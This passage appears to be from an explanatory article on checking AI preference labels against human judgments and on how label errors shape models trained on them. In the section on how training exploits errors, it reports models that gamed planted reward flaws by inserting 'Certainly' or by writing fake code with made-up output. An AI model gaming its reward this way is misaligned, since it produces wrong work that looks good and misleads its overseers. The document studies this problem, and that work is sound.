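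A model can even pass by giving every item the same label. When experts rated whether summaries were consistent with the article, 89 percent of the majority scores were 5 out of 5, so a model that gave every summary a 5 would pass, mostly through ties. Mistral, a small model, did pass on this question, apparently because it gave 5 about as often as the experts did. The paper suggests a correction that gives more weight to items with rare labels.

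Weak raters also make the test easier for a model to pass. If a company recruits careless people, a mediocre model may represent the group better than any of them does. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how well the raters agree and to use a smaller margin when agreement is low.

If only one expert is available, the test can check whether the model matches the expert more often than less qualified people do. A company that can reach its users could treat the user who wrote the prompt as the expert, and check whether the model or a contractor better predicts that user's choice. This compares the model and the contractor as proxies for the user, without treating the contractors' shared opinion as the standard.

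### When different people label different items

The original test requires the same people to label many of the same items, which is unrealistic if thousands of users each label five pairs. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a version without this requirement. This version repeatedly resamples the items and draws three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's label and checks whether agreement falls. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle several raters.

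By default, the model may increase disagreement by at most 10 percent. If agreement among people is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60, so agreement may fall by at most 0.06, to 0.34. The model passes if the fall stays within this limit in at least about 95 percent of the resamples.

In simulations with 100 items, 88 percent of models that were more accurate than the simulated people passed the test, as did fewer than 5 percent of those that were less accurate. With 200 items, 98 percent of the more accurate models passed. Omar and colleagues also tested 18 real models on 20 datasets. With each model's best prompting method, 47 percent of the model-dataset combinations passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17.

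Preference labels are a difficult case for this test, which only works when people agree at least somewhat. When human agreement is below 0.1, even a model that answers at random can pass, so the researchers recommend a minimum of 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences about AI output were below that. Agreement was 0.12 for images, 0.04 for videos and 0.01 for synthetic voices, but 0.28 for a dataset of preferences between text responses. A company whose raters hardly agree should first improve its question, or accept that users' tastes differ and predict the share of users who prefer each option.

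The researchers also ran the test within demographic groups, on a dataset where 123 people had judged the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed with all raters pooled, but only one, Gemma 3 12B, passed in each of the 13 groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters. They failed narrowly, and an adequate model can easily fail one of 13 tests by chance, so this is a reason to collect more labels from that group before drawing a conclusion.

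A stricter version also rejects models whose labels are more consistent than people's, which helps when variety matters. But it needs far more data. In simulations with 300 items, it accepted a model exactly as noisy as the people only 52 percent of the time.

### How many items are needed

If a test passes with only 100 items, it is because the test tolerates fairly large differences. Suppose the company wants to know whether the model agrees with a user on cooking questions 5 percentage points less often than another user does. Two users and the model label each pair. The first user's choice is the standard, and the company checks whether the second user and the model match it.

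Only pairs on which the second user and the model choose differently affect the comparison, since on the others both match the standard or both miss it. Let q be the share of pairs on which they differ and d the difference the company wants to detect. The number of pairs needed is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − d²) / d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size d. If the second user and the model differ on 30 percent of pairs (q = 0.30) and d = 0.05, the company needs 7.84 × 0.2975 / 0.0025, or about 930 pairs. It can estimate q from a pilot of about 100 pairs.

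| Second user and model differ on | Pairs to detect 5 points | Pairs to detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of pairs | 620 | 150 |
| 30% of pairs | 930 | 230 |
| 40% of pairs | 1,250 | 310 |

These numbers are for one domain. Three domains at 930 pairs each, with two human labels per pair, would take about 5,600 labels. At Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 or more per label, that would cost at least $5,600 and possibly well over $50,000. With only 100 pairs per domain, the company could reliably detect a difference of about 15 points but would probably miss a 5-point difference.

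Finding no significant difference in a small sample doesn't show that the model is as good as a second user. To show that the model is at most 5 points worse, the company would need about 740 pairs for a one-sided test with a 5 percent error rate, assuming the two are equally good and q is 0.30.

All of these figures hold only if the pairs are independent, which they aren't if the same person labels many of them. Survey researchers correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per rater and ρ is the correlation between results from the same rater. With 25 pairs per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the company would need 2.2 times as many pairs, or about 2,050 instead of 930. With five pairs per rater, it would need about 1,120, so recruiting more people can be cheaper than asking each person for more labels.

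## Tracing what drives the disagreement

A benchmark might show that a model agrees with users on only 55 percent of pairs of personal messages, but not why. The model may favor formal messages or whichever message comes second, or its labels may be close to random. Raters who contradict their own earlier labels would also lower the figure. One way to tell these causes apart is to change one thing about a message and see whether the model's label changes. Another is to look for features that predict its labels across many pairs. Both methods require human labels for the same items, because a model's preference is an error only if users don't share it.

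### Editing one feature at a time

The simplest edit is to swap the order of the two responses. Randomizing the order requires fewer judgments but reveals less. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, randomized the order in 27,734 pairs. People chose the second response almost exactly half the time, while GPT-5.1 chose it 53 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it 61 percent. These figures show only the overall preference for one position. If a model picks the first response because of its position in 10 percent of pairs, and the second because of its position in another 10 percent, it will choose each half the time even though order decides a fifth of its labels. Swapping the order of every pair would reveal this.

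Changing length or tone while keeping the content is harder. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) told GPT-4o to make a response about 50 percent longer by adding only redundant phrasing, restated examples and elaborations of existing claims. Only the rejected response in each pair was padded, so if a model switched to it, the padding was probably the reason. For tone, GPT-4o polished both responses. That shows whether polishing changes a model's labels, but a company would need to polish only one of the two to learn whether the model favors polished text.

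Edits can also damage the content. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six graduate students compared 500 edited answers with the originals to check, among other things, that the edits had kept all the facts and key points. A model that lengthens a text may also fix its typos, so in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues had a model rewrite each response to add a feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting were likely to appear in both.

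They tested five features this way, collecting three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. General-purpose models such as GPT-4o chose the more flattering response about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about 50 percent of the time, which is good evidence that the models are biased toward flattery. Models also chose responses with lists 89.5 percent of the time, but people mostly preferred these too. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 percent of the list pairs, so removing their preference for lists would have made them agree with people less often.

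As with the proxy reports of depression, matching overall rates can hide errors about individual cases. The reward models chose flattering responses about as often as people did but still disagreed with people on many pairs.

Controlled edits provide the best evidence about causes, but they cover only features the developer has thought of and usually exaggerate them. An edit may also change more than the intended feature. In one published example of a length edit, a sentence about the benefits of exercise gained details about jogging, 30 minutes a day and cortisol. A reader might prefer the longer version for those details rather than its length.

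### Comparing what predicts each set of labels

A developer can also study ordinary pairs without editing them. For each pair, the developer measures how the responses differ in length, formatting and other features, then fits one regression to the human choices and another to the model's. A feature with a much larger effect in the second regression may explain some of the disagreement.

Hou and colleagues did this for citations in scientific answers. Their regressions also controlled for the subject, the type of question and which models had written the answers. Otherwise, a feature common in a strong model's answers could look preferred only because those answers were better in other ways. Researchers and AI judges differed most in how strongly they favored unique content. Researchers were 4.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer with one standard deviation more unique content,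 and the effect was much stronger in all four AI judges.

The human regression has to use labels from the right people, because raters' tastes differ between datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that raters in two datasets, PRISM and MultiPref, favored politer responses, while raters in a third, from a public site for comparing chatbots, showed almost no preference for them.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, used a single regression to predict the human choice from both the model's score and the features. If length still helps predict the choice once the score is known, they infer that people value length more than the model does. They found this for all six models tested on 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous responses. The models also gave too little weight to creativity and too much to bold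 text.

This is the opposite of the excessive preference for length that Hou and colleagues found in two models. Some of the difference may come from whose judgments the models were compared with, since casual users and scientists want different things from an answer. The method may also explain some of it. If users and a model valued length equally but the model's scores contained random error, length would still help predict the users' choices, because it would recover some of the information lost in the noisy scores. The model would then wrongly seem to undervalue length. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that their estimates are associations and can mislead if the statistical model is wrong.

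### Finding features nobody listed

A regression can only include features that someone has decided to measure. Wedgwood and colleagues wanted to discover features automatically, using pairs from three public datasets. They left out prompts with an objectively correct answer and proceeded as follows:

1. They converted each response to an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one response's list from the other's.
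2. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for a typical pair. This restriction tends to make each feature easier to interpret.
3. They showed GPT-5.1 the five pairs on which a feature was strongest and asked it to describe the difference, such as whether one response refused a request that the other fulfilled.
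4. They tested the description on 100 other pairs. A second model saw only the description and the two responses, and said which response fit it better. Eighteen of the 32 descriptions passed.

They then estimated each feature's effect on the chance that response A wins:

P(A wins) = σ(α + βD + γx)

Here σ is the function that turned reward scores into probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model. D is 1 if A shows the feature more strongly and 0 if B does, and x is the difference in word count. The effect on win rate is the average change in this probability when D goes from 0 to 1 and x stays the same. For two responses of equal length, with α = −0.2 and β = 0.4, the probability rises from 45 to 55 percent, an effect of 10 percentage points. The researchers calculated this effect separately for people and for each model.

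Some of the differences would have been hard to guess. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all favored responses about concrete structures and measurable processes, while people favored those that allowed for flexibility and uncertainty. Features can also help explain self-preference, a known bias. GPT-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI's models 12 points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where only GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI response, the two responses differed in whether they fulfilled an inappropriate or harmful request. Some of the apparent self-preference may therefore come from how GPT-5.1 judges refusals.

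The researchers also applied the method to 10,418 pairs of comments from two Reddit forums, with GPT-5.1 as the only AI judge. On the academic forum, people tended to prefer shorter, more informal comments, while GPT-5.1 preferred longer, more formal ones. Because the estimates hold word count fixed, they are better evidence about formality than about length. On the legal forum, people liked automated replies that pointed to outside resources, which GPT-5.1 strongly disfavored. People were also more favorable than GPT-5.1 to advice to take matters into one's own hands, such as suing or installing surveillance equipment. On two features related to such advice, the effects for people and GPT-5.1 differed by about 16 points.

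These forum results need checking before anyone relies on them. GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users about 30 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and the paper doesn't explain why. Reddit users may reward what GPT-5.1 marks down. But a mistake in recording which comment won could produce the same figure, and correcting it would reverse the findings about people. Reading a few dozen of the comment pairs would probably show which explanation is right.

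Even when the labels are sound, the method leaves most of a model's behavior unexplained. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the 32 features predicted GPT-5.1's choices with a score of 0.61. A different method reached 0.81, but at most six of its features had a reliable description. The effects are also only associations. Because the formula controls only for length, two features that often occur together can both appear to explain the same preference. A developer who finds an apparent preference for formality would need to test it with a controlled edit that changes only the formality of a response.

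### Inconsistent or misaligned

A model and a person may agree that a response is accurate but rude, yet disagree about whether it is good. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) study how evaluators combine ratings of separate qualities into an overall score. They used about 27,800 human reviews of papers submitted to the ICLR 2024 conference, and about as many reviews by each of two models. Every review included ratings of presentation, soundness and contribution from 1 to 4, and an overall score from 1 to 10.

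For each type of reviewer, they fitted a preference function, which predicts the overall score from the three ratings. They assumed only that a higher rating never lowers the predicted score. In the 2026 reviews, raising one rating by a point added about 0.4 to the overall score when the other ratings were low and about 1.2 when they were high, so a weighted sum would be simpler but misleading.

They then calculated two quantities. Inconsistency is the average squared gap between the actual overall scores and those predicted by the best-fitting function. Misalignment is the average squared gap between the outputs of the model's function and the human one when both are given the same three ratings. The table also lists the square roots, which are in points on the scoring scale.

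| | Inconsistency | Typical gap | Misalignment with people | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.321 | 0.6 points | 0.971 | 1.0 point |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.139 | 1.1 points | 5.157 | 2.3 points |
| Human reviewers | 1.251 | 1.1 points | – | – |

Llama was about as inconsistent as the human reviewers, but its function was typically 2.3 points away from theirs. GPT-4o was far more consistent than people, but its function was still about a point away. For example, a reviewer whose overall score is always twice the presentation rating would be perfectly consistent, but would give every beautifully written paper an 8, including those that contribute nothing new. Human reviewers cared most about contribution, so they would often disagree with this reviewer, and asking it again would produce the same score.

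The human inconsistency figure combines thousands of reviewers with different priorities, so it doesn't show that each person is erratic. The misalignment figure also combines two kinds of error. GPT-4o may weigh the qualities differently from people, or it may weigh them the same way but score everything a point higher, which would be much easier to correct. The method also takes the three ratings as given, so a model that rates a trivial paper's contribution as excellent will still have zero misalignment if it combines its ratings exactly as people would.

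### Testing for excess consistency

The German spouses described their partners' party preferences as more orderly than they were, and a model may make a similar error. To test for this, the company can ask people and the model to rate the same messages for warmth, clarity and honesty, then compare how strongly the three qualities correlate in each set of ratings. If warmth and honesty correlate at 0.3 in people's ratings and 0.7 in the model's, the model may be deriving both ratings from one overall impression, which researchers who study grading call a halo effect.

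Comparing the halo effect in models and people can mislead when they grade different essays, as Sunkavalli (2026) found in *LLM Judges as Raters*. Good essays tend to be good in several ways, so Sunkavalli first removed the correlation between scores that overall quality would explain. The remaining correlation averaged 0.26 for 12 models grading Brazilian essays and 0.15 for trained people grading American ones, which suggested a larger halo effect in the models. When the models graded the same American essays as the people, using the same categories, the result reversed. On one set of essays, the median was 0.19 for the models, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. Sunkavalli ran this check after seeing the first result and considers the question open.

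If the model shows excess consistency, the company can ask about each quality in a separate call. This cut the median halo effect from 0.31 to 0.16 in Sunkavalli's test of six cheaper models. It won't always help, since Suchecki and Florès's simulated survey respondents answered each question in a separate conversation and were still too consistent.

The company should also compare the spread of ratings. On the Brazilian essays, the models' scores were on average 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest, on a scale of 1,000. The models seemed to avoid extremes, though part of this pattern would appear with any second rater, because some essays are in the top fifth only because the first person scored them too generously, and another rater will tend to score those lower. To avoid this, Sunkavalli sorted the American essays by one person's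 scores and compared the models with a second person. The models' scores were still compressed on two of the four essay sets, but not on the third, and the pattern reversed on the fourth. The company should compare the model with individual raters, because averaging several people's ratings shrinks their spread.

### Comparing model families

If a model's labels reflect what people prefer, other good models should produce similar labels. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on consumer choices. In the main task, a model read a short description of a traveler and gave the probability that the traveler would choose each of 300 US airports as a destination. Other tasks covered restaurants and household products.

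Each model's answers were fairly stable when the researchers repeated a question, especially its most likely answers. But the models disagreed with one another, even within a family. The two largest Llama models gave the same top destination for only 30 percent of 20 traveler profiles, and their top five never matched. Switching from the smallest Llama model to a larger one changed the probabilities more than any change to the prompt did. Switching between the two largest changed them about as much as changing the traveler's age did.

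Huang and colleagues had no human choices to compare with, so their results can't show which model was closest to real travelers. They do show that a stable answer may reflect one model rather than the population. A company that sees this pattern should test each model against its human benchmark.

Agreement between models is less informative than it seems. In the data from Wedgwood and colleagues, the three models agreed with each other about 82 percent of the time but with people only about 70 percent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far models share errors on preference pairs with trusted labels. They used five small open-weight models with two prompts each, and treated these as ten judges. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.21. The equivalent number of independent judges is:

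n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Survey researchers apply the same correction when one person labels many items. Ignoring it can produce false confidence. In a comparison of two sets of responses on 100 pairs, the difference was significant in 79 percent of samples when all 1,000 votes were treated as independent, but in 52 percent when each pair was counted once.

More capable models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93 percent of pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies hardly helped. On a set of safety comparisons, the three were right 71 percent of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68 percent of the time.

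The shared errors may come from the labels, because if a rater with unusual taste labeled a pair, every model that predicts the usual choice will appear to make the same error. Random mistakes in the labels had little effect on the correlation among the ten judges, but they could matter more for models that make few errors. Models also share errors on questions with a definite answer, however. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that three models' forecasting errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

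Disagreement between models is still a useful warning that at least one of them is wrong about the target.

### Choosing the next check

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order changes the AI label but not the human one | Position bias | Average both orders, then measure agreement again |
| An edit to length or tone shifts AI labels more than human ones | The model gives that feature too much weight | Have people confirm that the edit kept the content |
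| A feature predicts AI labels but not human ones | Too much weight on that feature, or on one that often accompanies it | Edit only that feature |
| The model is consistent, but its preference function differs from people's | Different priorities, or a constant offset | Subtract the average difference and see what remains |
| Ratings of separate qualities correlate more in AI labels than in human ones | One overall impression drives them all | Ask about each quality in a separate call |
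| Each model is stable, but the models disagree | The answer depends on the choice of model | Test each model against the human benchmark |
| The models agree with each other but not with people | Shared errors, or unstable human labels | Have the same people label those items again |

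## What label errors do to a trained model

A biased preference label can distort an estimate, as a biased survey answer does, but it also affects what a model learns to write, so the error can reach every user of the finished system. For example, if a company's AI labels favor longer messages than users do, a model trained on them may learn to write messages that are longer than users want.

### Random and systematic errors

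Suppose 70 percent of people prefer response A to response B. Given enough accurate labels, a reward model will score A higher than B by the log-odds of that preference, ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85. If the labeler reverses 20 percent of the labels at random, the share favoring A becomes:

0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.62

The difference in score shrinks to ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49, but A still scores higher. In general, reversing a random share e of the labels multiplies the majority's lead over 50 percent by 1 − 2e, so the preferred response stays ahead as long as e is below one half. Detecting the smaller lead takes about three times as many labels, which a developer can afford if the labels are cheap.

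Systematic divergence is more serious. Suppose people prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar responses 60 percent of the time, but the AI labeler prefers the longer one 60 percent of the time. The score for shortness should be ln(0.60 / 0.40) = +0.41, but the reward model learns −0.41. More labels only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. With 10,000 labels, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.45 to −0.37.

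Random and systematic label errors can produce the same raw agreement with people. If people prefer the shorter response in 60 percent of comparisons, and a labeler switches 20 percent of all labels from the shorter response to the longer one, the labels will favor the shorter response in only 40 percent. Raw agreement is then 80 percent, the same as if the labeler had reversed 20 percent of the labels at random.

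Reinforcement learning magnifies the difference. Lee and colleagues weighted the reward score at 0.95 and the penalty for moving away from the starting model at 0.05. If training fully optimized this objective, a score lead of d would multiply a response's odds by e^(19d), where 19 is 0.95 / 0.05. The table applies this formula to a model that at first writes short and long responses equally often and is trained with a reward that depends only on length.

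| Labels | Share favoring the shorter response | Score for shortness | Short responses after full optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 60% | +0.41 | 99.95% |
| 20% reversed at random | 56% | +0.24 | 99% |
| 20% changed, all toward longer | 40% | −0.41 | 0.05% |

Real training usually stops well before this point, so the actual shifts would be smaller. The random errors hardly affect the final model, but the systematic ones reverse its behavior. The first row also shows that accurate labels can turn a modest majority preference into nearly uniform behavior, which is bad for the 40 percent of people who prefer longer responses.

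Tests of noisy labels sometimes cover only random errors, which are the easier case. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) simulated AI labels by reversing 40 percent of labels at random. This would shrink a 70 percent majority to 54 percent, but the same response would still be favored. A method that copes with such labels may still fail when the errors mostly run in one direction.

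### How training exploits an error

The error rate in a fixed set of labels doesn't change, but scoring errors can become more common during reinforcement learning, because training favors any response that scores well, even if the high score is a mistake. If the reward model scores long responses too highly, responses may grow longer than any in the labeled pairs, and at those lengths the reward model's scores are least reliable. People may like the early changes, because a somewhat longer response often contains more useful detail. Over-optimization begins when the proxy reward, the score that stands in for human judgment, keeps rising while the quality people care about falls.

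Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this process on arithmetic problems, where they could measure the true error rate throughout. A program rewarded correct answers, and the researchers deliberately built errors into it. With an accurate program, the models improved from about 20 percent correct to about 90 percent. The errors had very different effects:

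- Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Consistently rejecting correct answers in a certain format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.
- Accepting wrong answers that were close to the right one made progress stall. By about step 50, the program was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the models had little left to learn from.
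- Accepting any answer that contained the word "Certainly" also made progress stall. The models added the word and otherwise mostly reasoned correctly.
- Accepting any answer that contained "python" reduced accuracy to almost zero. The models wrote what looked like computer code and made up its output.

The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produces fewer errors at first than accepting them on both sides, but it led to worse results, probably because it pushed the models toward consistently high or low answers. The errors were artificial and the problems had definite answers, so the effects may differ in size for preference labels. But a language model could similarly learn to exploit a reward model that favors a particular style.

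In a mild example from Lee and colleagues, the trained models often ended summaries with needless periods or spaces, possibly because the reward models scored such endings highly. This happened with both human and AI labels, and the researchers removed the extra characters before people rated the summaries.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) mathematically analyzes training on imperfect rewards and finds that some errors are harmless or even speed up improvement. A developer therefore can't judge the effect of label errors just by counting them. A benchmark also measures agreement on responses written before training, and the trained model may write quite different ones.

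### The main case for AI feedback

The best-known evidence that AI labels can replace human ones in training is still a 2023 study by Lee and colleagues. For each of three tasks, they trained one version of a small PaLM 2 model on human labels and another on labels from a much larger PaLM 2 model. People then ranked both versions' summaries and helpful replies against those of the starting model, which had not gone through reinforcement learning. For the third task, giving harmless replies, people rated each reply as harmless or harmful.

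| Task | AI labels matching human labels | Result with AI labels | Result with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78% | 71% preferred to starting model | 73% preferred to starting model |
| Helpful dialogue | 69% | 63% preferred to starting model | 64% preferred to starting model |
| Harmless dialogue | 72% | 88% rated harmless | 76% rated harmless |

The differences on the first two tasks were not statistically significant, and people liked the two trained versions about equally in direct comparisons. Much of the improvement in summaries came from their length. After adjusting for length, the researchers estimated win rates of 59 percent with AI labels and 61 percent with human labels. AI labels did clearly better on harmlessness, though this measure counts a needless refusal as harmless.

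These results do not show that the AI labels were right about individual pairs. The AI labels differed from the human labels on 22 to 31 percent of pairs. The reward models trained on AI labels were also worse at predicting new human choices on all three tasks. On helpful dialogue, for example, the reward model trained on AI labels was 67.8 percent accurate, compared with 76.0 percent for the one trained on human labels. Perhaps most of the errors had no consistent direction, or fell on pairs where both responses were about equally good. An average rating could also hide a group of users who were less happy with the model trained on AI labels.

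Agreement on single items still seems to matter, but the evidence is mixed. A better labeling prompt raised agreement on summaries from 76.1 to 78.0 percent, and people preferred the resulting model's summaries 59 percent of the time. Yet the reward model trained on the better labels predicted new human choices less accurately (74.2 against 77.9 percent). Lee and colleagues concluded that developers have to judge a reward model by training with it and asking people about the results. They compared only two prompts, so their results don't reliably show how much a two-point gain in agreement improves a model.

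On another dataset, of Reddit users' preferences, neither human nor AI labels meaningfully improved the model once the researchers corrected for length. So when AI labels have done as well as human ones, it is worth checking whether the human labels improved the model at all.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons are less favorable to AI labels for dialogue. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used direct preference optimization to train models on labels from either GPT-4o or people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each model's outputs with those of the starting model. For summaries, the model trained on AI labels won 59.2 percent of comparisons and the one trained on human labels won 60.2 percent, practically no difference. For dialogue, the figures were 49.2 and 55.7 percent, so training on AI labels brought no improvement.

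The human labels in this experiment may have been unusually consistent. The team's final reward model, which relied partly on these labels, predicted 91.8 percent of the dialogue labels in a separate test set, far more than the 72 to 76 percent Lee and colleagues achieved with human labels from the same source. Ordinary crowdworkers' labels might therefore have had a smaller advantage over GPT-4o's.

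A developer with a fixed budget can also buy far more AI labels than human ones. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared the two at equal cost, estimating $1.30 for a human example and one or two cents for a synthetic one. For $1,000, a developer could train on 769 human or about 98,000 synthetic examples of helpful dialogue. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data on helpfulness. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness, but human data never matched synthetic data on summaries.

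Synthetic data did better in this comparison partly because there was more of it. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because language models wrote the synthetic conversations and responses as well as labeling them. Better responses could therefore explain some of the result. An AI judge also decided which responses were better. On 50 comparisons per task, it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, but this check was small and done by people involved in the work.

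Spending more than a few hundred dollars on synthetic data brought no further improvement, and it lowered one model's helpfulness score. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that data from one generator and one labeler eventually adds little new information. Systematic errors in the labels would also make improvement level off. Mixing human and synthetic data at a fixed budget of $13,000 did not help. On summaries, for example, every mixture gave Llama 3.1 8B a win rate between 52 and 56 percent, compared with 59 percent for human data alone and 72 percent for synthetic data alone. Lee and colleagues had also found no benefit from combining human and AI labels.

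The training method can matter as much as the source of the labels. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), a small classifier supplied labels based on a model's internal activity, and four people judged the trained models. Models trained on these labels did worse than models trained on the original labels when the method was direct preference optimization, but better when it was a related method called IPO. The test covered only 250 pairs of responses across three setups, so the reversal needs confirming.

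A model can improve even when its training rewards contain no information about which answers are better, so improvement alone does not show that the labels were good. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes two versions of the same model trained on identical answers with identical random rewards. In one test, their average gains were 13.7 and 2.9 percentage points. A developer comparing human and AI labels should therefore also train a model on random labels, and count only the improvement beyond that model's as evidence for either source.

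### Evaluation by a related judge

Using the same AI model to label the training data and to judge the result can make a harmful change look like progress. Suppose training on AI labels makes every response longer without otherwise changing its quality. If people prefer the shorter response 60 percent of the time, the trained model will win only 40 percent of human comparisons with its earlier version. If the AI judge picks the longer response 60 percent of the time, the measured win rate will be 60 percent.

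Testing a reward model on held-out AI labels wouldn't reveal an error that all the labels share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that a reward model can accurately predict new labels from the same raters while reproducing any shift in judgment that affects all of them. The paper is mainly about human raters, but the same reasoning applies to an AI labeler.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much a judge favors models trained on its own output. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The large models then judged the small ones. Their leakage score would be 20 percent if, for example, each of two judges gave the model trained on its own answers 60 percent of the wins and the other judge gave that model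 40 percent.

The score was 23.6 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral 7B as the smaller model. It fell to 8.9 percent when the judges were different models from the same series as the ones that wrote the training data, and to 2.8 percent when they came from other series by the same companies. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero even when each judged the model trained on its own answers, so a related judge isn't always biased.

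The problem was also smaller for preference labels, with a score of 5.2 percent when GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between responses. This makes sense because a model that imitates whole answers can pick up much more of their style than one that learns only which of two answers won. Even a bias of this size could change the result of a close comparison, though, and it might build up if a developer repeats the cycle over several versions.

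The judges could not reliably recognize text from the models trained on their answers, so asking a judge whether it knows the author does not protect against the bias. A small trained classifier did identify, 82 percent of the time, which of the three sources a model had learned from. In a later test, rewriting responses to remove distinctive style cut the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. The bias was generally larger on subjective questions, such as writing, than on mathematics.

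An unrelated AI judge is better than a related one, but models from different companies share many errors, so the final comparison should include people. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a majority of AI judges preferred the trained model to its earlier version in 63.3 percent of comparisons, while a majority of human raters did so in 50.7 percent. Most of that gap came from ties. Among the comparisons with a winner, people chose the trained model 85 percent of the time, and the AI judges chose it 83 percent of the time. The AI judges correctly identified which model people preferred overall, but a developer would not have known this without asking people.

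### Updating the reward during training

If training makes label errors more common, a developer can look for them as they appear instead of trying to remove them all beforehand. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this approach with a cheap AI grader, which supplied the proxy reward, and an expert who could assess only a limited number of responses. One version works as follows:

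1. The expert scores some of the model's current responses and explains the scores in writing.
2. The researchers turn a few of these assessments into several scoring guides for the grader, and keep the three that best reproduce the expert's scores on other responses.
3. The model trains against the grader's scores for 50 steps.
4. The expert scores about 100 new responses. If the scores have held up, training continues. If they have clearly fallen, over-optimization has begun, and the procedure returns to the first step.

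Another version trains the grader further on the expert's written assessments. It does so at fixed intervals, without waiting for a decline.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI safety experiments. Training directly on the expert's scores, which required on the order of 100,000 assessments, raised those scores by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the experiment plans. The table shows how much of that improvement each method achieved, and how many times fewer assessments it needed.

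| Method | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original grader, stopped before scores fell | 8% | 39% |
| Updated scoring guides | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Further training of the grader | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer; all of it with 3 times fewer | All of it, with 10 times fewer |

Training the grader further worked much better than rewriting its instructions, which did not help with the experiment plans. The written explanations also mattered. On the story task, a grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores became over-optimized within 200 steps of every update.

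Timing also matters, because Ye and Benton found over-optimization difficult to reverse. The arithmetic experiments also support this. Egashira and colleagues found that using an accurate checker at every tenth step mostly prevented progress from stalling, but preventing a complete collapse required one at every second step.

The "expert" in these tests was a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5, which also measured the final improvement. The results therefore show that a weaker grader can learn to follow a more capable one, but not that readers would enjoy the stories. The researchers also ran each method only once or twice. Using human experts could still take a lot of time. For the experiment plans, the successful setup with the fewest assessments used 3,000 at the start and 1,500 more at each update. At ten minutes each, the first batch alone would take 500 hours.

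A company with a chatbot could use its own users for the regular checks. It could give some of them responses from before and after each stage of training and record which they choose. These choices would contain less information than an expert's written assessment, but they could show when further training was making the responses worse for users.

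## Choosing between replacing, routing and correcting

Regular checks by users cost time and money, so a company has to decide where human labels are worth paying for. It can use AI labels alone, send some items to people, correct the AI labels with a human sample, use people throughout, or combine all four in one project.

| Choice | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels alone | The model has passed a test on this task, and its remaining errors are cheap and have no strong direction | Whether an AI system gave in to a patient's demands, where models and clinicians almost always agreed |
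| Some items to people | The company can tell in advance which items the model labels badly | Cooking questions to the model, personal messages to people |
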